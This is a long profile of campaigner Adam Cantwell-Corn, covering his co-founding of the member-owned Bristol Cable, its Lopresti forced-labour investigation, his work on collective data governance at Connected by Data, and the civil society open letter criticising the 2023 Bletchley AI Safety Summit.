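# Adam Cantwell-Corn: from the Bristol Cable to AI campaigning at Connected by Data and the TUC

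## Who is Adam Cantwell-Corn, and what did he help build at the Bristol Cable?

Adam Cantwell-Corn is a British campaigner on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) who began in local journalism. After attending the University of Sussex, he co-founded the Bristol Cable in 2014, an investigative newspaper and website owned by its paying members. He left in March 2022. In January 2023 he joined Connected by Data, an organisation founded by Jeni Tennison that campaigns for communities to have a powerful say over data and AI. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving to work full time as policy lead on AI at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British trade unions.

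### Founding the Cable

The idea for the newspaper came from student discussions in 2011, but it took shape in 2014. In *A goodbye for now from Adam, a Cable co-founder*, Cantwell-Corn (2022) recalled hatching it with Alon Aviram in their front room in Easton, a district of Bristol, between long hours of hospitality work.

Sources disagree on how many people founded the Cable. Cantwell-Corn's farewell names two, himself and Aviram. The Independent's *Bristol Cable*, a profile from late 2017, describes three friends from the University of Sussex, the third being Alec Saelens. *How The Bristol Cable wants to 'democratise local media'*, published by the trade site Journalism.co.uk in 2014 before the launch, introduces Cantwell-Corn as one of six co-founders. Co-op News' *The Bristol Cable*, an article for the second anniversary, gives a "core collective of 10 people". These may well be different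 circles around one project, from the pair who had the idea to the volunteers who got the first issues out. Sources also differ on the launch date. The founders planned for July 2014, and the Cable marks its birthday in July, but Co-op News gives November.

Cantwell-Corn came to the project from community activism, work on asylum seekers' legal position and civil liberties campaigning. He and Aviram objected to the ownership of the local press and its effect on reporting. In November 2013 David Montgomery, chief executive of Local World, which then published the Bristol Post, had sent staff a memo about the "harvesting of content", in which councils, police forces, hospitals and businesses would supply material and upload some of it to the papers' websites themselves. Aviram told Journalism.co.uk that reporters were drifting away from their communities and recycling press releases. Cantwell-Corn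 wanted a publication accountable to its readers.

Mike Norton, editor of the Bristol Post, rejected all this in the same article. He called the founders "very misinformed" and said he did not recognise the newsroom they described. Norton said the Post had just taken on two reporters, its web traffic had grown 112% in a year, and it had far more people covering the city than the Cable "could ever hope to have". He accepted that outside bodies would be able to post press releases on the site, but said these would not replace reporting by trained journalists.

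Norton was right about the numbers. By late 2017 the Cable had six full-time staff, all on the minimum wage, and printed four issues a year instead of the twelve its founders had planned. The traffic figure is weaker evidence because it shows that more people were visiting the Post's website, while the founders had complained about where the articles came from and whom the owners answered to. Ownership was indeed concentrated. Six companies owned 80% of the UK's local media, according to 2015 figures from the Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, cited by the Independent. Neither side compared what the two newsrooms covered, which would be needed to settle the argument.

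Before publishing any journalism, the founders ran free workshops on how to do it, advertising 33 hours of them across May and June 2014. The trainers included journalists from the Guardian, the Independent and the Sunday Times, and the subjects included media law, reporting technique, mobile journalism and WordPress. The founders wanted residents to become contributors who could carry out their own long investigations.

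There was very little money behind this. The Bristol Cable's *About The Cable* lists £3,300 from crowdfunding, £1,500 from Co-operatives UK, the national body for co-operatives, and £1,600 from the cosmetics company Lush, a total of £6,400. (Co-op News puts the Lush grant at £1,500.) The Co-operatives UK money was spent on the workshops. In the longer term, Cantwell-Corn was counting on readers to become paying members.

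### Who pays, who votes and who edits

A co-operative is owned by its members, who each have one vote however much they pay in. Under the 2017 rules in The Bristol Cable's *Members*, anyone aged 16 or over who supports the society's aims can apply to join, and each member must normally hold at least one £1 share. Members also make a regular contribution, from £1 a month. Anyone can read all the Cable's journalism for free, because it has no paywall and gives away its print edition.

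The share gives a member a vote but no ordinary dividends, and members can lose no more than they put in. The Bristol Cable's *Finances, amalgamation and dissolution* allows profits to go into reserves, community purposes or capped interest on shares. If the society closes, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another non-profit body with similar restrictions, so members could not sell the paper and split the proceeds.

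Members vote mainly at the annual general meeting (AGM). The Bristol Cable's *AGM* requires a simple majority for most decisions and 75% of votes cast to expel a member or wind up the society. The quorum is 5% of the membership or 50 people, whichever is lower, so with 2,700 members it is 50, or just under 2% of them.

Each year the Cable's members elect the board and vote on the budget, according to Membership Guide, a handbook for newsrooms that rely on paying supporters. They also advise on two or three larger questions that the staff put to them, such as whether to cover a wider area around Bristol. Funding and advertising also come up, and the Cable gives an application for a Google grant as an example of a question for the annual general meeting. The rules give the board legal power to manage the business, but in practice it advises and the staff run the Cable day to day.

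A campaign on air pollution shows the whole process. At the 2017 AGM, about 120 members discussed whether the Cable should take sides on local issues, and most wanted it to. At a later members' meeting, about 30 people helped narrow the possible subjects to two, air pollution and safe injection sites for people with addictions. Staff then put both to all members online, and more than 600 people voted or joined the discussion. Air pollution won, and the Cable launched its Fight for Fair Air campaign in January 2019.

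Cantwell-Corn, whom Membership Guide interviewed as co-founder and coordinator, found yes-or-no votes limiting. He wanted "a temperature check or a steer" that the team could turn into a project. Over time, the staff asked members fewer open questions and gave them more worked-out options, with arguments for and against each.

In 2014 the founders had talked of rotating the editorship among members every month, but by the first AGM, in March 2015, a more restrictive arrangement had replaced that plan. The Bristol Cable's *The Results* (2015) describes an editorial group with no single editor. Members could join only if the group agreed, because the work demanded particular skills and a lot of time. The finance and events groups were open to anyone. Members could rank the topics they cared about, and did so with stickers at the AGM, but they did not commission or approve articles.

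The staff had no chief executive or editor-in-chief either. Cait Crosse, a former Cable organiser, explained the system in The Bristol Cable's *No CEO, no editor-in-chief* (2023). Each person has the final say over one area of work, and the team settles bigger matters by consent. A proposal passes if colleagues consider it good enough for now and safe enough to try, and the team works any objections into the plan. Crosse conceded that this can seem slow, but argued that hasty plans without staff support take more time later.

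As the Cable grew, a smaller share of its members attended the AGM. The 42 people at the first AGM were 26% of the membership, which puts the total at about 160. By the online AGM of November 2020, the Cable had about 2,700 members, and a little over 90 attended, roughly 3%. About 270 more voted for the board or sent in questions without attending, which brings participation to at most about 13%. Many more members, over 600, took part in choosing the campaign, which suggests that plenty of them will answer a specific question from home but won't give up an evening for a meeting.

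Cantwell-Corn had anticipated this by 2017, when he was planning software to involve members in decisions online. "There's only so many people you can fit in a room," he told the Independent that year. The Cable built its own membership system in 2020 and shared it as open-source code, partly to protect members' data and rely less on large technology companies.

### Could members pay for it?

In early 2016 the Cable had 540 members paying an average of £2.50 a month, which brought in £1,350 a month. It aimed for 2,500 members, which it expected would take it a long way towards self-sufficiency. At the same average payment, that many members would have brought in £6,250 a month, or £75,000 a year.

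Co-op News reported that the Cable had 1,400 members at its second anniversary, and the Independent reported 1,900 in late 2017. Those 1,900 paid an average of £2.70 a month each, or about £5,100 in total. But Cantwell-Corn told the Independent that the Cable was still a long way from sustainable. The target had changed by then, and he wanted 4,300 members paying around £3 a month, which would raise nearly £155,000 a year.

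The Cable passed its original target but never came near its second. Cantwell-Corn said it had almost 2,800 members when he left in March 2022. Membership had fallen to about 2,500 by September 2023, when the Cable launched a new recruitment drive, and the news industry publication Press Gazette reported that grants made up 61% of its funding. The drive aimed to raise membership income by half, or £60,000 a year, so members must already have been paying around £120,000 a year, about £4 a month each. In cash terms, that income was well above what the 2016 target implied.

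The Cable had the 2,500 members it once hoped for, each paying more than expected, but it still relied mostly on grants. Its costs had grown along with its income. A volunteer project had become an employer that, by Crosse's account, paid a living wage and pensions. According to Membership Guide, members provided 37% of revenue when there were 2,200 of them and 35% when there were 2,700.

The 2023 drive succeeded after Cantwell-Corn had left. The Bristol Cable reported in *The Cable's campaign succeeds* (2024) that it had reached 107% of its target, which released a £40,000 bonus from the Reva and David Logan Foundation, a funder since 2015. More than 600 existing members had raised their payments. Yet the Cable currently says that 35% of its income comes from members, 60% from grants and 5% from advertising.

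Cantwell-Corn wrote in his farewell that the Cable was free from advertisers' influence and owed nothing to corporate shareholders, and the accounts are consistent with that. They also show that the Cable could not keep its present size if a few foundations stopped giving. Members own the Cable and can vote on which funders it approaches, which gives them a real check on its funding, but they are not its main source of money. The Cable's stated goal is still to be funded entirely by its members.

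### The ice cream investigation

The best-known reporting under Cantwell-Corn's byline took five years and concerned Salvatore Lopresti, whose family business sold ice cream from vans at Bristol landmarks and who also let out property in the city. The first lead came in 2014, while the Cable was looking into working conditions in catering for its first front page. According to The Bristol Cable's *Finally exposed*, a kitchen porter told the paper to look at the company. In The Orwell Foundation's *Adam Cantwell-Corn and Alon Aviram*, the porter is instead a Cable co-founder, who hears the tip over the noise of a busy kitchen.

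Reporters traced three former workers, who all said they had been paid about £2 an hour in the vans. They also described a man, possibly two, who seemed to be under Lopresti's control. The Cable took advice from anti-slavery charities and solicitors and, with its sources' permission, gave evidence to the police. An undercover reporter for the Cable, whom its article does not name, then got a job with the business, earned little more than £3 an hour selling ice cream, and confirmed that one of the men existed.

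That man told the Cable he had worked for Lopresti from 2011 to 2016. Lopresti paid him £105 a week but took £75 of it as rent for a damp outbuilding, which left him £30. In summer he worked nine hours a day, six and a half days a week, and the Cable calculated his average pay at 55p an hour. A second man, from Poland, told detectives that over eight years he had worked twelve-hour summer days for £5 a day, and that Lopresti had kept his identity papers.

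In 2017 the Cable published only the findings on underpayment, to avoid damaging the police inquiry. Dozens of former workers and tenants then got in touch. The business denied the Cable's allegations against Lopresti.

Prosecutors charged Lopresti with requiring a person to perform forced labour between 2009 and 2016 and with assault causing actual bodily harm. He pleaded not guilty to both, and no court convicted him. His lawyers argued that vascular dementia made him unfit to stand trial, and a judge at Bristol Crown Court agreed. Albion Chambers' *Lucy Taylor secures Slavery and Trafficking Risk Order* (2019) records that a district judge granted the police a slavery and trafficking risk order on 8 May 2019. Such a civil order restricts what a person may do in future, and breaking it is a crime. The judge was sure there was a risk that Lopresti would commit a trafficking or slavery offence.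 BBC News' *Lopresti ice cream boss handed restrictions over 'slavery risk'* lists the restrictions, which include bans on employing staff, handling wages, holding workers' passports and housing them.

The Crown Prosecution Service then dropped its plan for a "trial of the facts", in which a jury decides whether an unfit defendant did the acts alleged. It left the indictment on file, so no criminal court tested the evidence. The Bristol Cable's *Ice cream boss Lopresti is slavery risk and banned from business* reports the family's response that Lopresti had not opposed the order, since he was already out of the business because of illness, and that he did not accept that all the allegations were true.

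A police spokesperson said the force had used the Cable's evidence to obtain the order, the first of its kind in the Avon and Somerset area. Officers also credited the council, the tax authority and two anti-slavery charities with helping to identify a vulnerable worker. The Orwell Foundation's entry overstates the outcome by describing two men as released from slave-like conditions. By the Cable's own report, only the Polish worker entered the government's support scheme, while the other man turned down repeated offers of help and went underground.

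In *Revealed* (2019), Bristol Cable reporters used restaurant CCTV and their own surveillance to suggest that Lopresti might be breaking the order. His lawyer insisted that he had complied with every term. Police interviewed Lopresti in October 2019 and took no further action at that time. The council, meanwhile, had withdrawn all the company's ice cream pitches on its land, citing the worker exploitation that the Cable had revealed.

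The investigation won the Local Journalism prize at the 2019 British Journalism Awards. Press Gazette (2019) named four winners: Adam Cantwell-Corn, Matt Woodman, Will Franklin and Alon Aviram. The judges praised the team's "grit and determination". In 2020 the work was shortlisted for an Orwell Prize, with only Cantwell-Corn and Aviram named. The main article also credits Saelens with additional reporting.

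Other successes of the Cable are harder to attribute to him. Its list of milestones includes a change in Bristol City Council's use of bailiffs for council tax debts, after a 2018 campaign, and a contribution to human rights cases about police surveillance tools, both of which the Cable claims for the organisation. Another reporter, Matty Edwards, described the bailiff campaign to Anthony Graham-Dillon in a 2018 interview for a London School of Economics blog. The items from around 2022 on The Bristol Cable's page *Adam Cantwell-Corn* are mostly podcast interviews, along with articles on Bristol's mayoral system and councillors' pay. By then reporting was only part of his job, since the Cable's *Issue 27*, from 2021, lists him under development.

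## How did he come to work on AI governance?

Cantwell-Corn came to AI through community organising and public policy, and was new to the field when he started. In his farewell to the Cable in March 2022, he wrote that most people who got in touch wanted to discuss its journalism, although it had begun in community organising. He thought running "a proper operation" was as essential as the reporting, and that meant investing in people and processes that would outlast any individual. He remained one of the Cable's thousands of co-owners.

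The farewell does not mention AI. The Cable had done related work when it contributed to court cases on police surveillance tools and built its own membership software. But when Cantwell-Corn later explained what he brought to his new job, he listed community organising, public interest media and what he was learning about public policy.

### From journalism to policy

He was already interested in policy at the Cable. He wrote in his farewell that communities, researchers and policymakers were contacting the paper every week, and that some asked what would have to change to support good journalism. His Connected by Data staff biography, *Adam Cantwell-Corn (he/him)*, mentions his work on policy for the "broken market" in quality journalism and his background in human rights law and youth work.

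Before joining Connected by Data, he worked for a not-for-profit that helped public services treat complex social problems as a whole, such as health inequalities and public participation in city government. The biography gives neither the not-for-profit's name nor his dates there, so the job may have overlapped with his last months at the Cable. He also took a master's degree in public administration at the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose at University College London (UCL).

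Connected by Data's advert for a part-time *Policy and Campaigns Associate* offered £200 to £300 a day for eight to ten days a month, on a renewable contract to the end of February 2023. The associate would help to influence a data protection bill, build coalitions with campaign groups, and find stories showing how data affects people collectively. The advert mentioned AI several times, but mostly alongside data. Applications closed on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so if Cantwell-Corn applied in the ordinary way, he chose this work before chatbots made it popular.

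Jonathan Smith, then the organisation's director of advocacy and campaigns, announced the appointment that December in *Weeknotes*, the staff's regular public updates. Smith (2022) praised Cantwell-Corn for working as an "impact producer", someone who uses a story to win a change in policy, and mentioned his UCL degree.

The short contract turned into more than three years. By 30 October 2023, Cantwell-Corn was Senior Campaigns and Policy Officer, according to the press release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). By May 2024 he was Head of Campaigns and Policy, according to a TUC press release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*. He also worked part-time at the TUC before joining full time, and an OECD speaker profile lists his TUC title as Tech Policy Lead.

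### Why Tennison founded Connected by Data

Jeni Tennison launched Connected by Data on 1 March 2022, the month Cantwell-Corn left the Cable. She has a doctorate in AI and had been chief executive of the Open Data Institute, which works with companies and governments on how they share data. A Shuttleworth Foundation fellowship paid for her time and, according to Connected by Data's *About us*, gave the organisation $275,000 by February 2024. The Mohn Westlake Foundation gave an early grant of £100,000. Connected by Data is a non-profit company and has no group like the Cable's thousands of paying co-owners. Most of the funding it lists came from foundations.

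Tennison thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from data scandals. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, Facebook users who completed a quiz also gave access to data about their friends and relatives. Many commentators responded that people should own their data. In *Why this?*, Tennison (2022) argued that such proposals leave each person to act alone, without the power people could have together. She set out to supply what she found missing: a persuasive public case for collective decisions, practical ways of making them, and laws requiring organisations to act on the results.

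Connected by Data's *Global Digital Compact Consultation Input Submission* (2023) to the United Nations defines data governance as the process of deciding how to collect, structure, process, use and share data. Collective data governance means making those decisions through the groups that the data affects, as well as through each person's consent and rights.

### What consent cannot do

The weaker part of Tennison's case against relying on individuals is that people are bad at making choices about their data. They lack the time and knowledge, companies design the options to steer them, and refusing often means doing without a service they need. In *We need a more collective approach to data governance*, Tennison (2022) described setting up a Google email account and being unable to work out which "smart features" to accept, despite her expertise. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, whose work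 Tennison draws on, cites an estimate in *Democratic Data* (2021) that an average user would need 76 days to read all the privacy policies they encounter in a year. Shorter policies and fairer designs could fix some of this.

They could not fix the other part, which is how organisations use data. A bank once judged a loan application mainly on what it knew about the applicant. It can now compare the applicant with thousands of similar people and base its predictions on their behaviour, so those people's choices about sharing data help to decide whether the applicant gets a loan. Tennison (2020), in *individual collective community*, called the people who supply data "donors" and the people a decision affects "victims", while conceding that "victims" is misleading when they benefit. The two groups may be the same people or may not overlap at all. One of Viljoen's examples is a tattoo database,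 which someone could use to infer that a person belongs to a gang even though that person never contributed to it.

*Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) uses satellite navigation as a plainer example of harm from data that identifies nobody. Suppose all 10,000 drivers in a town use the same navigation app and have agreed to share their location. The app combines their data into a congestion map. When the main road jams, it sends 500 cars an hour down one residential street. Most drivers save a few minutes, but people on the street get more pollution, more danger and a worn-out road, even though the residents who drive agreed to the same terms as everyone else.

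Suppose one of these residents withdraws her consent and has her records deleted. The app still has data from 9,999 other drivers, so its map hardly changes and the cars keep coming. A neighbour who doesn't drive has no consent to withdraw. To protect the street, someone has to make a decision that covers all the drivers.

That someone could be the council, which can already close a street to through traffic without a new data law. Tennison accepts this, and notes that the navigation company TomTom was reportedly discussing changes to its routing with the European Commission. She wants to add rights for affected groups to be consulted, to see how a system works and to take its operator to court. The law firm AWO, commissioned by Connected by Data, tested the need for these rights in three British scenarios: police patrols planned from old crime data, surge pricing on trains, and social media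 moderation that removes legitimate posts. In all three, the data did not describe the people affected, so they had no individual data protection rights to use. Tennison concluded from this work that the law left gaps in consultation, redress and transparency. AWO's scenarios support the case for new rights better than the navigation example does, because ordinary local politics already offers a remedy for traffic.

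Individuals would still make choices about data, but within limits set by collective decisions. Tennison compares data with food: people may decide to lick a bowl of raw cookie dough, but regulators are supposed to keep plastic out of their meals. Her examples of collective decision-making include laws passed by parliament, ethics boards for health data, citizens' juries, and data co-operatives, some of which already exist. European data protection law also lets organisations use data without consent for certain public tasks, such as a census, and she counts this as democratic governance. The dispute is therefore over how much to add to individual rights, and who should exercise the new powers.

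The second of these is the harder problem. A "community" might be a trade union with elected officers, or everyone an algorithm has scored badly, most of whom have never met. Connected by Data held a discussion on the meaning of the word in October 2023, which Singh (2023) wrote up in *Connected Conversation*. One of Tennison's opening questions was how formally constituted a community had to be. Members of a group can also want opposite things. If an insurer uses more data to set prices, some customers will pay less and others more, so a vote among them would still leave some of them worse off.

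Lubin (2023), in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, urged caution about recognising such rights in international human rights law but did not reject them outright. Tennison's 2024 report discusses his worry that they could weaken individual rights or empower unjust groups. Several advocacy organisations answered in *In this together* (2023) that individual and collective rights can strengthen each other. That seems right for the residents in the navigation example, who lose nothing by gaining a say over traffic. It is less obviously right when a majority wants to use data about a minority. Tennison admitted in 2020 that her preference for collective control was personal and political, and that other people give individual choice more weight.

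### Machines are social before they are technical

In *Weeknotes* in February 2023, three weeks into the job, Cantwell-Corn began with a line he attributed to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, that machines are social before they are technical. He took this to mean that people should ask who owns an algorithm, what it is for, whom it affects and whether those people have a say, as they have always done with new technology, back to the mechanised loom. He did not oppose the technology, and thought it could bring "great and widespread benefit" if people designed and used it for that purpose.

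He argued that organisations use data in aggregate and the effects fall on society, so data must be governed collectively too. That conclusion needs more support than he gave it. An elected government that regulates AI is already governing it collectively, even if it never speaks to the people a particular system affects. His questions about ownership and having a say suggest a more demanding form of collective governance, in which those people take part directly. He planned to bring campaigns on justice, education and work together around common goals, and this plan later became the Data and AI CSO Network.

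The Cable's founders had asked nearly the same questions about the local press: who owned it, whom it answered to, and whether residents could influence it. This comparison is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how similar the questions are. In the note, Cantwell-Corn drew only a looser connection, saying that he hoped to use his experience of organising and public interest media to link everyday life with the big picture.

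Cantwell-Corn asked similar questions about newspapers and AI, but his answers differed. At the Cable, he dealt with ownership by starting another newspaper and giving every member a vote. In 2023, he wanted to change AI policy by changing how people talked about the technology, and did not propose that communities build and own AI systems. A reader who disliked the Bristol Post could stop reading it, whereas a job applicant may not know that an algorithm has rejected them. That makes a say over AI more important than a say over a newspaper, and harder to arrange. Few members attended the Cable's annual meetings, although all had chosen to join, which suggests that it may be difficult to get people to take part in decisions about AI.

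His habits as a journalist carried over more directly. By 24 February he was looking for people whose experiences could explain the subject to the public. In *Weeknotes*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) complained that both dystopian exaggeration and technocratic cheerleading lost sight of people. He was particularly interested in "decision subjects", people affected by a decision whether or not it uses their personal data. He started with workers, and spoke to trade unionists and organisers in universities, the creative industries and parcel delivery. He also worried that reporters take people's stories and time and may give little back, and he promised to make these relationships reciprocal.

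Connected by Data had already settled on this approach when it hired Cantwell-Corn, who had practised it for years. The job advert had asked for such stories, and before he arrived Smith had reported research by a colleague, Libby Young, which found that stories about data need people in them to reach the public.

In December 2023, Cantwell-Corn still described himself as a learner. He wrote in *Weeknotes* that he had become immersed in "a new vocabulary, community and organisation", and compared it to learning a language by moving to where people speak it. Underneath, he recognised "age-old questions" about who directs a technology, who benefits and who bears the burdens. His case depended very little on how the models work, which helps to explain how a newcomer could campaign on AI within months. It also meant that he had to rely on others for technical judgements, including how far AI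 might change society. In *Adam's leaving blog*, from May 2026, he recalled learning from podcasts, reading and his colleagues, and wrote that after three years "the uncertainty has barely moved".

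## What did he campaign for around the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

Cantwell-Corn wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say in how governments handle it, and he wanted governments to deal with the harm it was already doing. He used the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, to press both points publicly through an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. He also worked less visibly on the Data and AI CSO Network, an informal forum for civil society organisations (CSOs) such as charities, unions, campaigns and community groups.

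### A forum instead of a coalition

Many British groups were working on data and AI in 2023, but mostly separately. Some dealt with technical questions, others with policy for a single sector, lobbying or media coverage. Cantwell-Corn later described them as "fragmented, siloed and sometimes competitive". Since September 2022, before he arrived, Connected by Data had been bringing some of them together to discuss a data bill. In 2023 it added regular calls, away days and group chats on the messaging app Signal.

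Cantwell-Corn did not want a formal coalition because it would have shut out too many groups. In December 2023 he wrote that the participants "don't all share the same analysis or focus". Later members included Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, which campaign on digital rights and surveillance, but also the Church of England, the consumer group Which? and the children's charity NSPCC. These groups would struggle to agree on a single AI policy, but they could still swap information, promote each other's research, hold events together and submit joint amendments to legislation. The drawback is that such a loose forum cannot speak for all its members, so each campaign has to collect its own supporters.

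Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* put the Network at over 40 organisations, and its *Annual Report 2025–26* at over 140 participants. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but the Network clearly grew. About 100 people attended a February 2024 workshop for charities new to the subject, and many joined the Network afterwards.

When he left in 2026, Cantwell-Corn admitted that convening such different groups was "a real challenge" and that "we have learnt as much as we have succeeded". One reason, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25*, is that funders' requirements generally give organisations little incentive to collaborate. Coordination also needs funding. Connected by Data paused its 740-subscriber data policy newsletter when the grant for it ended.

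### Two data bills

The Network's main target in Parliament was the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, the Conservative government's plan to loosen data protection law after Brexit. More than 30 people from civil society joined a call about it in March 2023. According to Connected by Data's *Open Call on DPDIB Mk2* (2023), they generally wanted the government to amend it heavily, split it up or scrap it. They objected that it would reduce record-keeping, limit the assessments organisations make before automating decisions, let private companies' work count as scientific research, and let a minister appoint the regulator's board.

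Ministers saw the same changes as a benefit of leaving the European Union. Connected by Data's *Seizing The Moment* summarises the Lords debate of December 2023. In that debate the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, put the economic gain at £10.6 billion over ten years and promised to keep high standards of protection. By then the government had added 240 late amendments, including powers to look into benefit claimants' bank accounts. Peers from several parties complained about the amendments.

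Connected by Data sent the Commons committee a clause-by-clause list of amendments, gave oral evidence in May 2023 and briefed peers. None of its amendments to this bill became law, because the bill fell in the "wash-up", the last days before an election, when the parties agree which unfinished bills to rush through. Connected by Data credits the Network with creating enough opposition to stop the bill, and blocking it had been one of its stated aims. The opposition probably made the bill harder to rush through, but the July 2024 election came earlier than expected, and with a few more months the government might well have passed it.

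Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, left out the provisions that campaigners disliked most. A working group from the Network produced joint briefings on what remained, but Connected by Data names no amendment that resulted. It concluded that campaigners need an issue with strong popular appeal to change such a bill significantly, particularly in the Commons. The bill became law in 2025.

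### The letter to Rishi Sunak

Connected by Data, the TUC and Open Rights Group coordinated the open letter and released it on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Cantwell-Corn later counted it among the Network's interventions. In its press release, the TUC referred to more than 100 civil society organisations, but also to "organisations, experts and campaigners", so the total seems to include individuals.

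The signatories were unusually varied. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists British unions such as Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists, the main American union federation, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also signed. Individual signatories included Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council.

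The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They called it a closed-door event, too concerned with "remote 'existential risks'" from frontier AI, the most advanced systems, whose makers were also trying to shape the rules. They contrasted these risks with harms that people already suffered: being sacked by an algorithm, being profiled by a lender based on identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited methods of predicting crime. They also said that a few large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses.

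The letter's signatories wanted a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law, a regulator or a number of seats. This made the letter easy for very different groups to sign, but it gave the government no specific proposal to accept or refuse.

Cantwell-Corn's own statement in the press release was blunter and broader. He called the letter a challenge to "the unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests" and wanted a rethink of AI policymaking at home and abroad. Among his partners, Kate Bell of the TUC objected to "tech bros and politicians" deciding the future of AI, and Abby Burke of Open Rights Group mentioned "apocalyptic risks", a phrase that Computer Weekly attributed to the letter.

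### Who got into Bletchley Park

The official guest list appeared the day after the letter. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry, but no trade union. It also omits Connected by Data, Open Rights Group, Amnesty and Liberty. The list does include some critics of the industry, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, signed the letter and attended the summit.

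The figure of 46 makes the government look better than it should, since most of these were universities, academies and research institutes. One was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body chaired by Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit.

Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Clifford had announced a limit of 100 attendees, explaining that the venue was small. A week after the summit, he and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, answered MPs' questions. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records the Labour MP Dawn Butler saying that some organisations had felt left out. Mian did not dispute this, but thought the reporting "slightly overdone". He said it had been really important to have civil society there, and mentioned earlier discussions with the Royal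 Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK.

The small venue explains why the guest list was short, but not why industry got 40 places and unions got none. Discussions with two learned academies and a trade body don't make up for that, so the complaint about workers was right. The letter's careful wording on civil society, "selective and limited", also holds up, but Burke went too far in claiming that the government had excluded critical experts and activists. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which attended the summit, made much the same criticism of Bletchley the following year.

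The second day was even more restricted, and Clifford told the MPs that it had its own invitation list. Sunak chaired a session at which nine AI developers agreed with a group of friendly governments to allow safety testing of new models before release, while ministers from all 28 countries met separately.

Connected by Data also tried to show that including the public was practical. It recruited 11 people by lottery to follow the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the summit, and to question speakers and write recommendations. This People's Panel on AI called for a continuing national conversation about the technology. The panel met outside the summit and had no part in the governments' decisions.

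### Were the risks speculative?

Clifford argued for a summit on frontier AI because he thought new models were about to surprise governments. He told the committee that he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what these models would be able to do, he said, and by default almost anyone would be able to use them. He also rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, because a year was already a long time in AI.

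Mian also argued that regulators could already use existing law to deal with biased lending or misuse of personal data, but no public body could test a frontier model for danger. The government was setting up the AI Safety Institute to do that testing, with £100 million over two years.

Sunak himself had said that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that governments should prepare because the consequences would be so serious. Scientists were worried too, not only companies with something to sell. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reports that 25 leading AI scientists thought governments had done too little about advanced AI in the six months after Bletchley. They were criticising the summit process from the opposite side.

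The summit gave some attention to present harms. One roundtable covered bias, and officials demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. But Clifford accepted that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and Mian's division of labour depended on regulators doing their share. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that the government's standard for disclosing public bodies' use of algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year. Such systems can do harm, and Amnesty International UK cited its own 2021 research on a discriminatory one that the Dutch tax authorities had used to look for childcare benefit fraud. A week before the summit, Sunak had promoted AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud in Britain.

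The charge of speculation was partly fair. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from existing models was relatively low, and he called it an open question whether these models could help someone carry out a large cyber-attack or plan a biological attack. But answering that question required testing the models, which governments had only just begun to do. The signatories were right that people were already being harmed, but wrong to treat this as a reason for governments to spend less time on frontier systems.

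They also considered the future, writing that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They did not explain how, but plausibly both problems need some of the same institutions. A regulator that can demand records from an employer that uses software to sack people will have inspectors and legal powers that it could also use on an AI developer. But the technical work is quite different, because checking a recruitment tool for bias does not teach anyone how to find out whether a frontier model could help to plan a biological attack.

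### Coverage, and the summits that followed

The campaign's own log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the week from 30 October, including coverage by the Financial Times, the Guardian and the BBC's main evening news bulletins. Some entries are the same article in different outlets, such as an Associated Press report that ABC News and the Houston Chronicle also ran, but this was still a lot of coverage for a small organisation.

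There is much less evidence that the letter affected policy. Connected by Data claims that it forced politicians to address the role of workers and civil society. Cantwell-Corn was more modest in 2026, writing that the coverage "helped to pull AI's societal harms into the frame". He thought the relationships formed through the Network mattered more. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to include a wide range of groups in discussions about AI. This resembles what the letter asked for, but many others had made the same complaint, and no source links the promise to the letter.

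In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Cantwell-Corn welcomed the greater attention to known harms and a British grant programme on AI's effects across society, which he hoped would cover work, public services and market concentration. But he attacked the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had signed as "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its own rules. He saw a subtler form of capture in research, because companies fund academics and own the computing power they need, and so shape the experts governments later hire. To counter this, he proposed public support for independent expertise.

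Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told the same publication that governments had to discuss every risk, speculative or not. She also saw some regulatory capture in the voluntary commitments, and compared them to letting drug laboratories write their own rules. The two camps disagreed much more about which dangers deserved most attention than about whether companies should be free to regulate themselves.

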